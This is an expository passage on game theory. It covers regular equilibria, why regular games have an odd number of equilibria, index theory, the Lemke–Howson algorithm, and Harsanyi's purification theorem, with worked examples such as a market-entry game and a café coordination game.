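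Repetition does cause trouble when it makes a player's own strategies equivalent. This happens in sequential games, where players move in turn. In the payoff table of a sequential game, a strategy is a complete plan, and it includes moves for situations that may never arise. Take a firm, the entrant, that can stay out of a market or enter it. If it enters, the incumbent firm can yield or fight:

| | Incumbent plans to yield | Incumbent plans to fight |
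|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | 1, 1 | -1, -1 |

The equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent yields is strict, so it is regular. But if the entrant stays out, the incumbent never has to act and gets 2 with either plan. Let $f$ be the probability that the incumbent plans to fight. Entering gives the entrant $1 - 2f$, so staying out is a best reply whenever $f$ is at least 1/2. Staying out together with any $f$ from 1/2 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and all the equilibria on this line are deficient.

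Six payoffs determine this game, two for each of its three endings. Changing them slightly moves one end of the line of equilibria, but the incumbent's tie remains, and so does the line. All nearby games with the same order of moves are therefore irregular. These games have measure zero in the space of two-by-two tables, but they fill a region in the space of payoffs for the three endings. Breaking the tie would require the incumbent's payoff to depend on its plan even when the entrant stays out, and no change to the six payoffs can do that.

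Now suppose that entering leaves the entrant with $-1$ whatever the incumbent does:

| | Incumbent plans to yield | Incumbent plans to fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | -1, 1 | -1, -1 |

The entrant will obviously stay out. Staying out is an equilibrium with any $f$ from 0 to 1, and there are no other equilibria, so the game has no regular equilibrium. The predicted outcome is still as firm as any in game theory, since the equilibria differ only in a plan that the incumbent never carries out.

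The same fault affects every equilibrium that leaves some decision point unreached. Suppose the player who would move there uses strategy $s$, and let $s'$ be a strategy that differs from $s$ only at that point. Both give the same payoff. If the player does not use $s'$, it is an unused best reply, which a regular equilibrium cannot have. If the player uses both, their payoffs stay equal when the others shift probability among strategies they already use, because the decision point remains unreached. The derivatives of the equation setting the two payoffs equal are then all zero, so the indifference Jacobian is singular. A regular equilibrium of a sequential game must therefore reach every decision point with positive probability. No pure equilibrium of chess is regular, because it reaches only the positions in one line of play.

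Van Damme warns that the theorem on almost all games may be of limited value for sequential games. He adds that every nontrivial sequential game has an irregular table, which is slightly too strong. If entering gave the entrant 1 against a yielding incumbent and 0.5 against a fighting one, the entrant would always enter and the incumbent would yield. This is the only equilibrium, and it is strict, so the game is regular even though the table still contains the incumbent's tie.

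For sequential games it makes more sense to count the different outcomes the equilibria produce. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that this number is finite for almost all payoffs at the endings. In Pahl's version, if no player forgets what they knew or did earlier, then for almost all such payoffs there are finitely many components, and all the equilibria in a component lead to the same distribution over endings. The first entry game has two components, the strict equilibrium and the line, and two outcomes. The second has one component and one outcome.

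### Games that continue over time

Another remedy is to apply the test separately at each point where players act, as Doraszelski and Escobar do for dynamic stochastic games. They consider Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state and must be a best reply in every state, even one that play never reaches. If we treat the situation after entry as a separate state, the incumbent has to yield there, since fighting costs it 2. Each entry game then has only one equilibrium, and it is strict.

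Doraszelski and Escobar prove that for almost all choices of the payoffs per period, every Markov perfect equilibrium is regular in this sense. One of their examples is a market with room for only one of two firms. In each period a firm can leave for good and collect a scrap value. Suppose a firm earns nothing while both are present and 1 per period when alone, the scrap value is 5, and firms discount payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per period. In each of the two strict equilibria, one firm leaves at once and the other stays. In the third equilibrium, each firm leaves with probability 1/9 per period. The determinant there is about $-3$, so this equilibrium is also regular.

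The general proof does not carry over directly, because the value of continued play is a complicated function of the probabilities. Doraszelski and Escobar get around this by holding future behaviour fixed. A player's total payoffs are then a linear function of the payoffs per period, and we can invert this function. For example, in a game with only one state, let $u(a)$ be a player's payoff from the action combination $a$, $\delta$ the discount factor, and $v$ the value of continued play. The total payoff from $a$ is $W(a) = u(a) + \delta v$. The average of $W$ under the players' strategies is $v$, so if we know $W$ we can recover $u(a)$ as $W(a) - \delta v$. The one-period games that the players face can therefore have any payoffs, just like ordinary games.

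The other step replaces Sard's theorem with a generalisation, the transversality theorem, which removes the need to solve for any payoffs. Suppose that the derivatives of the test equations with respect to the probabilities and the payoffs together have full rank wherever the equations hold. Then for almost all payoffs, the derivatives with respect to the probabilities alone have full rank at every solution.

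The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibria in a particular application are regular. Repeated games, for example, have the same payoffs in every state, so they are again a thin family. Doraszelski and Escobar therefore check a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets $1+g$ and a lone cooperator gets $-g$. In one equilibrium, both players cooperate with probability $\sqrt{g/(\delta(1+g))}$ until somebody defects, and defect from then on. With $g = 1$ and $\delta = 0.8$, the probability is about 0.79. Doraszelski and Escobar compute the determinant and find that this equilibrium is regular.

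The transversality method also works when players choose from a continuum of strategies. *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses a version of it to prove that in typical games of this kind, two different pure equilibria never give the players the same total payoff. With $n$ players who each choose $d$ numbers, a pair of equilibria has $2nd$ unknowns and must satisfy $2nd$ first-order conditions. Requiring equal totals adds one more equation, so there are more equations than unknowns and typically no solution.

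### Many strategies, few outcomes

In some games, a set of rules called a game form assigns an outcome to each combination of strategies, and the players care only about the outcome. In voting, for example, many combinations of ballots elect the same candidate. In such games, even the equilibrium payoffs can form a continuum that persists under small changes in how the players value the outcomes.

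Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2014), in *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Outcome Game Forms*, give an example with three players and only three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Player 1 chooses N, E, S or W, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses U or D:

| | L and U | R and U | L and D | R and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | $a$ | $a$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| **E** | $b$ | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| **S** | $a$ | $c$ | $a$ | $c$ |
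| **W** | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ |

Player 3's choice matters only if player 1 chooses N or E, and player 2's choice matters only if player 1 chooses S or W. Suppose players 1 and 3 value $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 2, 1 and 0, while player 2 values them at 2, 0 and 1. If player 2 plays L and player 3 plays U, each with probability 2/3, player 1 gets 4/3 from any of the four rows. Player 3 is indifferent if player 1 chooses E twice as often as N, and player 2 is indifferent if player 1 chooses S twice as often as W.

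These conditions don't fix the probability $w$ that player 1 chooses N or E rather than S or W. Any $w$ from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. Player 2's payoff is $4/3 - w/3$, so it can be anything from 1 to 4/3.

When all four rows are in use, the support sizes are 4, 2 and 2, which Rudov and colleagues' polygon inequality rules out for a regular equilibrium. Player 1's indifference requires three equations to hold, but only two probabilities, one for each of the other players, can be adjusted to satisfy them. Here the third equation holds automatically, because N against player 3's mixture and S against player 2's mixture give the same lottery over $a$ and $c$, whatever the outcomes are worth. Changing the 48 payoffs in the full table independently would destroy this coincidence. But those payoffs depend on only nine numbers, the players' values for the outcomes, and the coincidence survives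 every small change in them.

Litan and colleagues credit Srihari Govindan and Andrew McLennan with the first example of this kind, which had three players and six outcomes and appeared in 2001. A two-player example with four outcomes followed in 2008. However, for almost all values of the outcomes, the equilibria produce finitely many distributions over outcomes if there are only two outcomes, or if there are two players and three outcomes. Litan and colleagues prove the same for three players with two strategies each.

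### How hard is it to recognise a degenerate game?

For two-player games, computer scientists usually work with nondegeneracy, a stronger condition than regularity. A two-player game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy with $k$ pure strategies in its support has more than $k$ pure best replies. Van Damme notes that almost all two-player games are nondegenerate, and that all equilibria of a nondegenerate game are regular. But nondegeneracy also restricts strategies that nobody plays in equilibrium. For example, the entry game in which the entrant always does better by entering is regular but degenerate, because the incumbent has two best replies to an entrant that stays out.

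Du (2009), in *On the Complexity of Deciding Degeneracy in Games*, proved that deciding whether a two-player game is degenerate is NP-complete. Degeneracy is easy to confirm once a suitable mixed strategy is given, but no known method finds such a strategy quickly in every large degenerate game, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof turns a standard hard problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of $n$ clauses, each involving three variables. The column player has seven strategies for each clause, one for each way to make it true. If a satisfying assignment exists, the column player can mix equally over $n$ strategies that agree with it. The row player then gets $1/n$ from each of $n$ matching rows and also from an extra row that always pays $1/n$, which makes $n+1$ best replies to a mixture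 of $n$ strategies. Other rows each pay slightly more than 1/2 against two contradictory columns. If the column player used two such columns with probability $1/n$ each, one of these rows would pay more than $1/n$, and the $n+1$ tied rows would no longer be best replies. Du shows that the game is degenerate only if a satisfying assignment exists.

Nondegeneracy is easy to check when every payoff is 0 or 1. Such a game is nondegenerate exactly when each column of the row player's table and each row of the column player's table contains a single 1. (Du's version of this result also allows columns with no 1, but all the rows tie against such a column, so the game is degenerate.) For two players with three strategies each, 729 of the 262,144 such games are nondegenerate.

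Du's theorem does not settle how hard it is to decide whether a game is regular, which is a weaker requirement than nondegeneracy. Checking whether a single equilibrium of a two-player game is regular is easy, since it only requires listing the best replies and computing two determinants.

*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) gives practical reasons why algorithms that search for equilibria need nondegeneracy. One method tries every pair of supports and needs the indifference equations for each pair to have a unique solution. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path of strategy combinations to an equilibrium, but in a degenerate game the path may branch. The usual fix is to change the payoffs by tiny amounts, but the solver then finds the equilibria of a slightly different game. In the game where players gain only by meeting at café A, the solver may therefore miss the equilibrium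 at B.

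## Why do regular games have an odd number of equilibria?

The regular café games have three equilibria and rock-paper-scissors has one. Joachim Rosenmüller and Wilson each proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has an odd number. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) credits Harsanyi with showing that the number is finite, but Harsanyi credited Wilson. Harsanyi's proof gradually turns the game into one with a single equilibrium and follows the equilibria as the game changes.

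### Adding logarithms to the payoffs

Choose a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and let player $i$ maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,U_i(\sigma) + \lambda \sum_k \ln \sigma_i(k).$$

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so when $\lambda$ is positive every player gives every pure strategy positive probability. The new payoff is also strictly concave in the player's own probabilities, so the first-order conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a best reply. No inequalities remain. With a reference strategy $r_i$ and the payoff gaps $G_i^k$ from the regularity test, the conditions are

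$$(1-\lambda)\,G_i^k + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i(k)} - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i(r_i)} = 0.$$

Multiplying by both probabilities clears the fractions:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_i(r_i)\,\sigma_i(k)\,G_i^k + \lambda\,[\sigma_i(r_i) - \sigma_i(k)] = 0.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ these are the equations of Harsanyi's test, which is why the test contains two probability factors. At $\lambda = 1$ the players no longer affect one another, and each player's best strategy is to play all pure strategies with equal probability.

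In the coordination game where meeting at café A pays 2 and meeting at B pays 1, every solution with $\lambda > 0$ has both friends going to A with the same probability $x$. (Each friend's best reply rises with the other's probability of going to A, which rules out unequal pairs.) The two equations then become one:

$$(1-\lambda)\,x(1-x)(3x-1) = \lambda\,(2x-1).$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Solutions for $x$ |
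|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.06, 0.30, 0.97 |
| 0 | 0, 1/3, 1 |

The solutions form two curves. One starts at $x = 1/2$ when $\lambda = 1$ and ends with both friends at A when $\lambda = 0$. The other starts at the equilibrium at B, rises to $\lambda \approx 0.096$ at $x \approx 0.19$, and comes back down to the mixed equilibrium.

### Why the other equilibria come in pairs

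The curves behave the same way in every regular game. The solutions with $0 \le \lambda \le 1$ and no negative probabilities lie in a bounded region, a cylinder whose cross-section is the set of strategy combinations. Harsanyi shows that the curves have these properties.

1. Exactly one curve starts at $\lambda = 1$, because there is one solution there and the Jacobian at it is nonsingular.
2. No curve stops inside the cylinder. The equations are polynomials, and a curve that solves polynomial equations always has a unique continuation, even through a point where it crosses another curve. Followed far enough, it reaches the boundary of the cylinder.
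3. No curve reaches the side of the cylinder while $\lambda$ is positive, since some probability would then be zero. It can leave only at $\lambda = 1$ or $\lambda = 0$.
4. A curve that arrives at $\lambda = 0$ does so at an equilibrium of the original game, because a limit of equilibria is an equilibrium of the limiting game.
5. Exactly one curve arrives at each equilibrium of the original game.

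The curve that starts at $\lambda = 1$ cannot return there, so it ends at an equilibrium, which Harsanyi calls the distinguished one. Curves join the remaining equilibria in pairs, so the total number of equilibria, including the distinguished one, is odd. This number is finite because polynomial equations have only finitely many solution curves.

The proof also shows, without using a fixed-point theorem, that every regular game has an equilibrium. Every other game is a limit of regular games, so it has an equilibrium too.

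The distinguished equilibrium depends on where the first curve starts. If we weight the logarithms so that both friends start at $x = 0.1$ instead of 0.5, the first curve leads to B, and the second connects the mixed equilibrium to A.

### Where the proof needs regularity and quasi-strictness

Only the fifth property needs the game to be regular and quasi-strict. Harsanyi uses regularity to show that one solution curve passes through each equilibrium. The Jacobian is nonsingular at $\lambda = 0$, so the implicit function theorem gives exactly one solution near the equilibrium for each small $\lambda$. The proof does not require the Jacobian to be nonsingular for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

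The implicit function theorem does not guarantee that the nearby solution consists of probabilities. If strategy $k$ is unused at the equilibrium, its probability is zero there, and it must not become negative as $\lambda$ rises. Differentiating the equation for $k$ at $\lambda = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\sigma_i(k)}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{G_i^k}.$$

Quasi-strictness makes the gap negative, so the probability rises and the curve enters the cylinder. For example, at the equilibrium at B, the gap for A is $-1$, and each friend's probability of going to A starts to rise at rate 1.

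The same formula explains why the false solutions of the test equations do not affect the count. If Ann plays A and Ben plays B, the equations hold at $\lambda = 0$, but Ann's gap for B is $+1$. Her probability of B would become negative, so the curve leaves the cylinder.

Two deficient equilibria show how the fifth property can fail. The game where the friends gain only by meeting at A has two equilibria. In one of them, both friends go to B, and each has an unused best reply. In any solution with $\lambda > 0$, each friend goes to A with probability above 1/2, so no curve reaches this equilibrium.

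In the Solan game, the mixed equilibrium uses every strategy but has a singular Jacobian. If all three players choose $a$ with probability $\tfrac12 + z$, all the equations reduce to

$$z\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,z\,(1-4z^2) - 2\lambda\big] = 0.$$

One solution is $z = 0$ for every $\lambda$, a straight line from the start to the mixed equilibrium. The other factor gives a second curve from the mixed equilibrium to the pure equilibrium at $z = 1/2$. Both curves end at the mixed equilibrium, and the game again has two equilibria.

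A game can have an odd number of equilibria without being regular. For example, the matching-pennies game with Cleo has one equilibrium, and it is deficient.

### A sign for each equilibrium

Each regular equilibrium has an index of $+1$ or $-1$, the sign of the determinant of minus the Jacobian:

$$\text{index}(\sigma) = \operatorname{sign}\,\det(-DF(\sigma)).$$

In every regular game, each equilibrium has index $+1$ or $-1$, and the indices sum to $+1$. Equilibria with index $+1$ therefore outnumber those with index $-1$ by exactly one, so the total number of equilibria is odd.

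In the coordination game, the Jacobian determinants are 4 when both friends go to A, 1 when both go to B and $-4/9$ at the mixed equilibrium. The matrix has two rows, so negating it does not change its determinant. The indices are therefore $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$.

The minus sign matters when the number of equations is odd, because reversing the sign of an odd number of rows reverses the sign of the determinant. Adding the option for Ann to stay at home gives a third equation:

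| Equilibrium | Determinant of the Jacobian | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | $-6$ | $+1$ |
| Both go to B | $-1/2$ | $+1$ |
| Mixed | $4/81$ | $-1$ |

Without the minus sign, the signs would sum to $-1$. Van Damme leaves it out of his formula for the sum, although he correctly says that every pure equilibrium of a regular game has index $+1$.

The curves explain why the indices sum to $+1$. Let $F$ be the left side of the equations with logarithms and $x$ the vector of probabilities. A point that moves along a curve must satisfy

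$$D_xF\,\dot{x} + D_\lambda F\,\dot{\lambda} = 0,$$

where dots denote velocities. By Cramer's rule, we can choose its speed so that $\dot{\lambda} = \det D_xF$ along the whole curve. The weight then rises where the determinant is positive and falls where it is negative. On a curve that joins two equilibria, $\lambda$ rises from zero at one end and falls back to zero at the other, so the determinants at the two ends have opposite signs and the indices cancel.

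On the curve from $\lambda = 1$ to the distinguished equilibrium, $\lambda$ moves in the same direction at both ends, so the two determinants have the same sign. At $\lambda = 1$, each player's part of $-D_xF$ has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and its determinant is the number of that player's strategies. The distinguished equilibrium therefore has index $+1$, and so does the total. (If two curves cross, the point has zero velocity at the crossing, but slightly different weights on the logarithms remove the crossing.)

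Van Damme uses the same logarithms but follows Ritzberger in treating the equations as a vector field, which gives a direction of movement at every strategy combination. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, if a field points outward everywhere on the boundary of a region like this one, the indices of its zeros sum to $+1$. The logarithms push probabilities away from zero, so van Damme's field points inward, not outward as he writes. The theorem therefore applies to minus the field, which explains the minus sign.

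*The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) illustrates the rule in one dimension with a graph. If the graph of a smooth function from $[0,1]$ to itself starts above the diagonal and ends below it, it must cross the diagonal downwards once more than it crosses upwards. Downward crossings have index $+1$ and upward ones $-1$. The best reply in the coordination game with $\lambda = 0.05$ is such a function, crossing downwards at 0.06, upwards at 0.30 and downwards at 0.97.

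The index does not depend on Harsanyi's equations. *On Sustainable Equilibria* reports a proof by Demichelis and Germano that any continuous map gives the same indices if its fixed points are the equilibria and it varies continuously with the payoffs.

### Pure equilibria require mixed ones

In a regular game every pure equilibrium is strict, and every strict equilibrium has index $+1$. For an equilibrium with no mixing, minus the Jacobian has the determinant

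$$\prod_{\text{unused } k} (-G_i^k),$$

and every factor is positive because all the gaps are negative.

If a regular game has $k \ge 1$ pure equilibria, they contribute $+k$ to the sum of the indices, which must equal $+1$, so at least $k-1$ other equilibria have index $-1$. These must be mixed, because all the pure ones have index $+1$. The game therefore has at least $2k-1$ equilibria.

Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *A Bound on the Proportion of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Generic Games*, state the result in terms of the total number of equilibria. In almost all games with $2\alpha+1$ equilibria, at least $\alpha$ are mixed. One passage of van Damme's survey gives $2k-1$ as the minimum number of mixed equilibria in a game with $k$ pure equilibria, but this is the minimum total. The coordination game, for example, has two pure equilibria and one mixed one, so $2k-1=3$ is the total.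 Van Damme states the bound correctly later in the survey.

Some games have exactly the minimum number of equilibria that their strict equilibria require. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose one of three bus stops, numbered 1 to 3, and each loses the square of the difference between their stop numbers. Meeting at any stop is a strict equilibrium. There are also two equilibria in which both mix equally over the same two neighbouring stops. Mixing over stops 1 and 3 is not an equilibrium, because stop 2 would then be better. The game has five equilibria, three strict with index $+1$ and two mixed with index $-1$.

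Other games have more. *On Sustainable Equilibria* discusses a game in which two players each get 10 if they choose the same one of three options and 0 otherwise. It also has three pure equilibria, but any two options can now form the support of a mixed equilibrium, and so can all three:

| Equilibria | Number | Index of each |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 3 | $+1$ |
| Mixing over two options | 3 | $-1$ |
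| Mixing over all three | 1 | $+1$ |

A mixed equilibrium can have index $+1$ or $-1$. If it is the only equilibrium of a regular game, as in rock-paper-scissors, its index must be $+1$.

If we find three strict equilibria in a regular game, the bound implies that at least two mixed ones remain to be found. The rule can show that a list is incomplete but not that it is complete, because the indices of the missing equilibria may cancel.

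### The Lemke–Howson path

For two players, Lemke and Howson proved in 1964 that the number is odd, using an algorithm that finds an equilibrium. Van Damme describes the algorithm using labels, one for each pure strategy of either player. Ann's mixed strategy carries the labels of the pure strategies she does not use and of Ben's best replies to it. Ben's carries the labels of the pure strategies he does not use and of Ann's best replies to it. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy is either unused or a best reply, which means that the two together carry every label.

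The algorithm allows one label to be missing and follows a path until it appears. Take matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match, and let "Ann heads" be the label that may be missing:

1. Ann starts with heads, and Ben plays his best reply, tails. Ann carries the labels "Ann tails" and "Ben tails". Ben carries "Ben heads" and "Ann tails".
2. "Ann tails" appears twice, so Ann can give up her copy. She shifts probability from heads to tails until Ben is indifferent, at 1/2. Her strategy then carries the label "Ben heads".
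3. "Ben heads" now appears twice, so Ben gives up his copy. He shifts probability from tails to heads until Ann is indifferent, also at 1/2. His strategy then carries "Ann heads", the missing label, and the pair is an equilibrium.

The algorithm requires a nondegenerate game, where no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than pure strategies in its support. Each strategy of a player with $K_i$ pure strategies then has at most $K_i$ labels, and only finitely many have exactly $K_i$. When a player drops a duplicate label at one of these strategies, they can move in only one direction, which leads to another such strategy. The path therefore cannot branch or revisit a point, and because there are finitely many points, it must end at an equilibrium.

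The other equilibria lie on paths of the same kind, with an equilibrium at each end. In the coordination game, if "Ann at A" may be missing, the algorithm starts with both friends at A and stops there, because this is already an equilibrium. Another path leads from the equilibrium at B to the mixed one, as Ann raises her probability of A to 1/3 and then Ben does the same. If "Ann at B" may be missing instead, the algorithm starts and stops at B, and the other path joins A to the mixed equilibrium. A single run of the algorithm may therefore find only one of the three equilibria.

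*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* shows that these paths have a direction and that the two ends of each path have opposite indices, as with the logarithmic curves. It also connects the method to determinants, so for two players the sum rule follows from the paths too.

Knowing that the number of equilibria is odd helps bound it. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) counts the starting point of the algorithm as an artificial equilibrium, which makes the total even. If one player has two strategies and the other has $n$, the real and artificial equilibria correspond to different corners of a polygon with at most $n+2$ corners. A nondegenerate game of this size therefore has at most $n+1$ equilibria if $n$ is even and at most $n$ if $n$ is odd. In 1994, the same parity argument led Christos Papadimitriou to define the complexity class PPAD, which contains search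 problems whose solutions must exist because a path that starts somewhere must also end somewhere.

Wilson and Rosenmüller extended the algorithm to more than two players in their 1971 proofs. With more than two players, each player's payoffs contain products of the others' probabilities, so the path is curved and each step requires solving nonlinear equations. In *A Path-following Polynomial Equations Systems Approach for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin give what they describe as the first detailed version of Wilson's method that programmers can implement. Their version also handles degenerate games.

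### How the count breaks at an irregular game

In an earlier example, Ann and Ben both receive $t$ for Top and Left, 0 for Top and Right, 1 for Bottom and Left, and $-1$ for Bottom and Right. The number of equilibria changes as $t$ passes through zero:

| $t$ | Equilibria | Indices |
|---|---|---|
| slightly negative | (Top, Right), a mixed one, (Bottom, Left) | $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ |
| 0 | Top with any probability of Left up to 1/2, and (Bottom, Left) | the line has no regular points; $+1$ at (Bottom, Left) |
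| slightly positive | (Bottom, Left) | $+1$ |

When $t$ is slightly negative, a logarithmic curve joins (Top, Right) to the mixed equilibrium. Along this curve Ben plays Left less than half the time, so Right must be better for him. This requires Ann to play Top with probability above $2/(2-t)$, which approaches 1 as $t$ rises to zero. With the logarithmic terms, she plays Top that often only if $\lambda$ is tiny, so the curve flattens towards $\lambda = 0$ and becomes the line of equilibria at $t = 0$.

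No curve with positive $\lambda$ reaches the line at $t = 0$. Ann always plays Bottom with some probability, so Ben prefers Left and plays it more than half the time, which makes Ann prefer Bottom. The only curve runs from the start to (Bottom, Left), so Harsanyi's pairing leaves out infinitely many equilibria.

The labelling argument also fails at $t = 0$. Both of Ben's strategies are then best replies to Top, so Top has three labels although Ann has only two strategies. Every strategy of Ben's that plays Left with probability at most 1/2 has the remaining label, "Ann Top", so the whole line is fully labelled.

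The two equilibria that disappear when $t$ becomes positive had indices $+1$ and $-1$, so the remaining indices still sum to $+1$. Likewise, whenever payoffs move from one regular game to another, the number of equilibria can change only by an even number, and the indices of those that appear or vanish sum to zero.

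## Can small private payoff differences explain a mixed equilibrium?

In the coordination game, Ann and Ben each get 2 if they meet at café A and 1 if they meet at café B. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to A with probability 1/3, which makes the other indifferent between the cafés. Since Ann is indifferent, she loses nothing by always going to A or by tossing a fair coin instead. Her probability of 1/3 matters only because it keeps Ben indifferent, and she gains nothing from that. Van Damme adds that it may be hard to accept that people make important decisions by tossing a coin.

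Harsanyi proposed an answer in another 1973 paper. He supposed that the payoffs in the table are only approximate, because each player also has small likes and dislikes that the others cannot see. If Ann feels like walking towards A today, she strictly prefers it and doesn't randomise. Ben doesn't know her mood, so he can only assign probabilities to where she will go. On this view, a mixed strategy describes what the other players expect. Game theorists call this explanation purification.

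### Private moods in the coordination game

Suppose each friend receives an extra $\varepsilon x$ for going to A, wherever the other goes. The number $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, each friend has their own, and neither knows the other's. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that Ann and Ben go to A. Ann's payoff from A exceeds her payoff from B by $3q - 1 + \varepsilon x$, so she goes to A when $x$ is above a threshold. Since $x$ exceeds a threshold $s$ with probability $(1-s)/2$, a friend who goes to A with probability $p$ must have the threshold $1-2p$. At the threshold the two cafés are equally good, which gives

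$$3q - 1 + \varepsilon(1-2p) = 0, \qquad 3p - 1 + \varepsilon(1-2q) = 0.$$

The only solution is

$$p = q = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{3-2\varepsilon}.$$

| Size of the shock $\varepsilon$ | Probability of going to A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.321 |
| 0.01 | 0.332 |
| limit as $\varepsilon \to 0$ | 1/3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each friend goes to A when $x$ is above 0.357 and to B when it is below. Neither randomises, and the chance that $x$ exactly equals the threshold is zero.

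The two pure equilibria also remain. A friend who expects the other at B loses 1 by going to A, and a mood worth at most 0.1 cannot make up for that. Like the original game, the game with shocks therefore has three equilibria for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

The thresholds adjust until each friend's odds leave the other close to indifferent, so that a small mood can decide where the other goes. The distribution of moods therefore does not set the odds. If both friends were in the mood for A on 80% of days, the threshold would be higher, and each would still go there on about a third of days.

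### Where the theorem needs regularity

In Harsanyi's general model, player $i$ receives $u_i(y) + \varepsilon x_i(y)$ in outcome $y$ and privately learns all the shocks $x_i(y)$ before choosing. Different players' shocks are independent. Each player's shocks have a joint density that is continuously differentiable, positive inside some ball around zero, and zero outside it. The shocks need not average zero.

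In the game with shocks, a player's gain from one strategy over another is a constant plus a weighted sum of shocks. This gain equals zero with probability zero, so almost every realisation of the shocks leaves a single best reply. As van Damme states the theorem, if a regular game has $K$ equilibria, then for every small enough $\varepsilon$ the game with shocks has exactly $K$ equilibrium combinations of strategy probabilities. One of them converges to each original equilibrium as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and pure strategies can produce them all.

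The proof uses both parts of the regularity test. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the two equations above become the indifference equations of the original game, and their Jacobian has determinant $-9$. The implicit function theorem, with $\varepsilon$ as the parameter, then gives exactly one solution near $p = q = 1/3$ for each small $\varepsilon$. It also gives the rate at which the solution moves, and here each probability falls at rate 1/9, which agrees with the formula. Quasi-strictness means that unused strategies pay strictly less, so small enough shocks never make them worth using.

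Since almost all games are regular, almost every mixed equilibrium has an explanation of this kind.

### A shorter proof with weaker conditions

Thirty years later, Govindan, Reny and Robson (2003), in *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem*, relaxed the conditions on the shocks. Their proof doesn't require a density, only that, whatever the others do, a player has probability zero of being exactly indifferent between two pure strategies. The shape of the distribution may also change as the shocks shrink. The café example needs this version because Ann's shock for A is the same wherever Ben goes, so her shocks in the four outcomes have no joint density in four dimensions.

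The proof compares two functions of the probabilities with which players choose their strategies. The function $f$ is the left side of the regularity test's equations. For each strategy, $h$ is the probability that it is the best reply once the shocks arrive, minus the probability that the player currently chooses it. The zeros of $h$ are the equilibria of the game with shocks.

1. Draw a small region around the regular equilibrium that contains no other zero of $f$.
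2. Change $f$ gradually into $h$ through the blends $t\,h + (1-t)f$, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. Because the Jacobian of $f$ is nonsingular at its zero, a standard result in topology guarantees that $h$ also has a zero in the region, unless some blend has a zero on the region's boundary.
3. Suppose a blend did have a zero on the boundary, however small the shocks. In the limit, some player would be using inferior strategies with positive probability. Add up that player's components of $f$ and of $h$ over the best replies. The sum for $f$ is positive because the best replies pay more than the reference strategy. The sum for $h$ is positive because a player with tiny shocks almost always chooses a best reply, and the current odds do so less often. A blend of two positive numbers cannot be zero.

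Doraszelski and Escobar, who extend this argument to dynamic stochastic games, point out that it relies on quasi-strictness as well as on the Jacobian.

The weaker conditions guarantee at least one nearby equilibrium, but there may be more. Suppose each friend's shock to A is very close to $+\delta$ with probability 1/3 and very close to $-\delta$ otherwise. Each friend going to A with probability exactly 1/3 is an equilibrium, because each then prefers A exactly when the shock is positive. There are also equilibria with probabilities of about $1/3 - \delta/3$ and $1/3 + \delta/3$. Friends with positive shocks in the first, and those with negative shocks in the second, are almost indifferent and divide between the cafés. Harsanyi rules this out by requiring a positive density, which does not allow a gap between the likely values.

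### What happens at a deficient equilibrium

When the friends gain only by meeting at A, and both get 1 if they do, the corner where both go to B is deficient. With the same uniform shock as before, Ann's payoff from A exceeds her payoff from B by $q + \varepsilon x$, where $q$ is the probability that Ben goes to A. Even if she is sure that Ben will go to B, she prefers A whenever $x$ is positive, which is half the time. The same holds for Ben, so each goes to A at least half the time, and A is better for both by at least $1/2 + \varepsilon x$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, this is positive for every $x$, so both always go to A. Repeating the argument gives the same result for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. Both going to A is therefore the only equilibrium however small the shocks are, and no equilibrium converges to the corner as they shrink.

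The threshold equations have a solution near the corner, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is $p = q = -0.125$, and probabilities cannot be negative. This would not happen if the equilibrium were quasi-strict.

Going to B is weakly dominated here, so A is never worse and is sometimes better. If the shocks keep the same distribution shape as they shrink and favour A with some fixed probability, they eliminate the equilibrium in which both friends go to B, because the chance of meeting at A does not shrink with them. If the shape changes, that equilibrium can survive. Suppose the shock lowers a friend's payoff from A by between $2\delta$ and $4\delta$ on most days and raises it by up to $2\delta$ on a fraction $\delta$ of days. If each friend goes to A only on the good days, the chance of meeting there adds $\delta$ to the payoff from A, which is too little to offset the loss on other days. This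 is an equilibrium, and it converges to both friends always going to B as $\delta$ goes to zero.

The distribution of the shocks also matters in the Solan game, whose mixed equilibrium uses every strategy but has a singular Jacobian. If each player has a private shock to the payoff from $a$ that is equally likely to be positive or negative, it remains an equilibrium for each player to choose $a$ with probability 1/2. If the shock is positive 60% of the time, there is no equilibrium near 1/2 once the shocks are small, and if it is positive 40% of the time, there are two.

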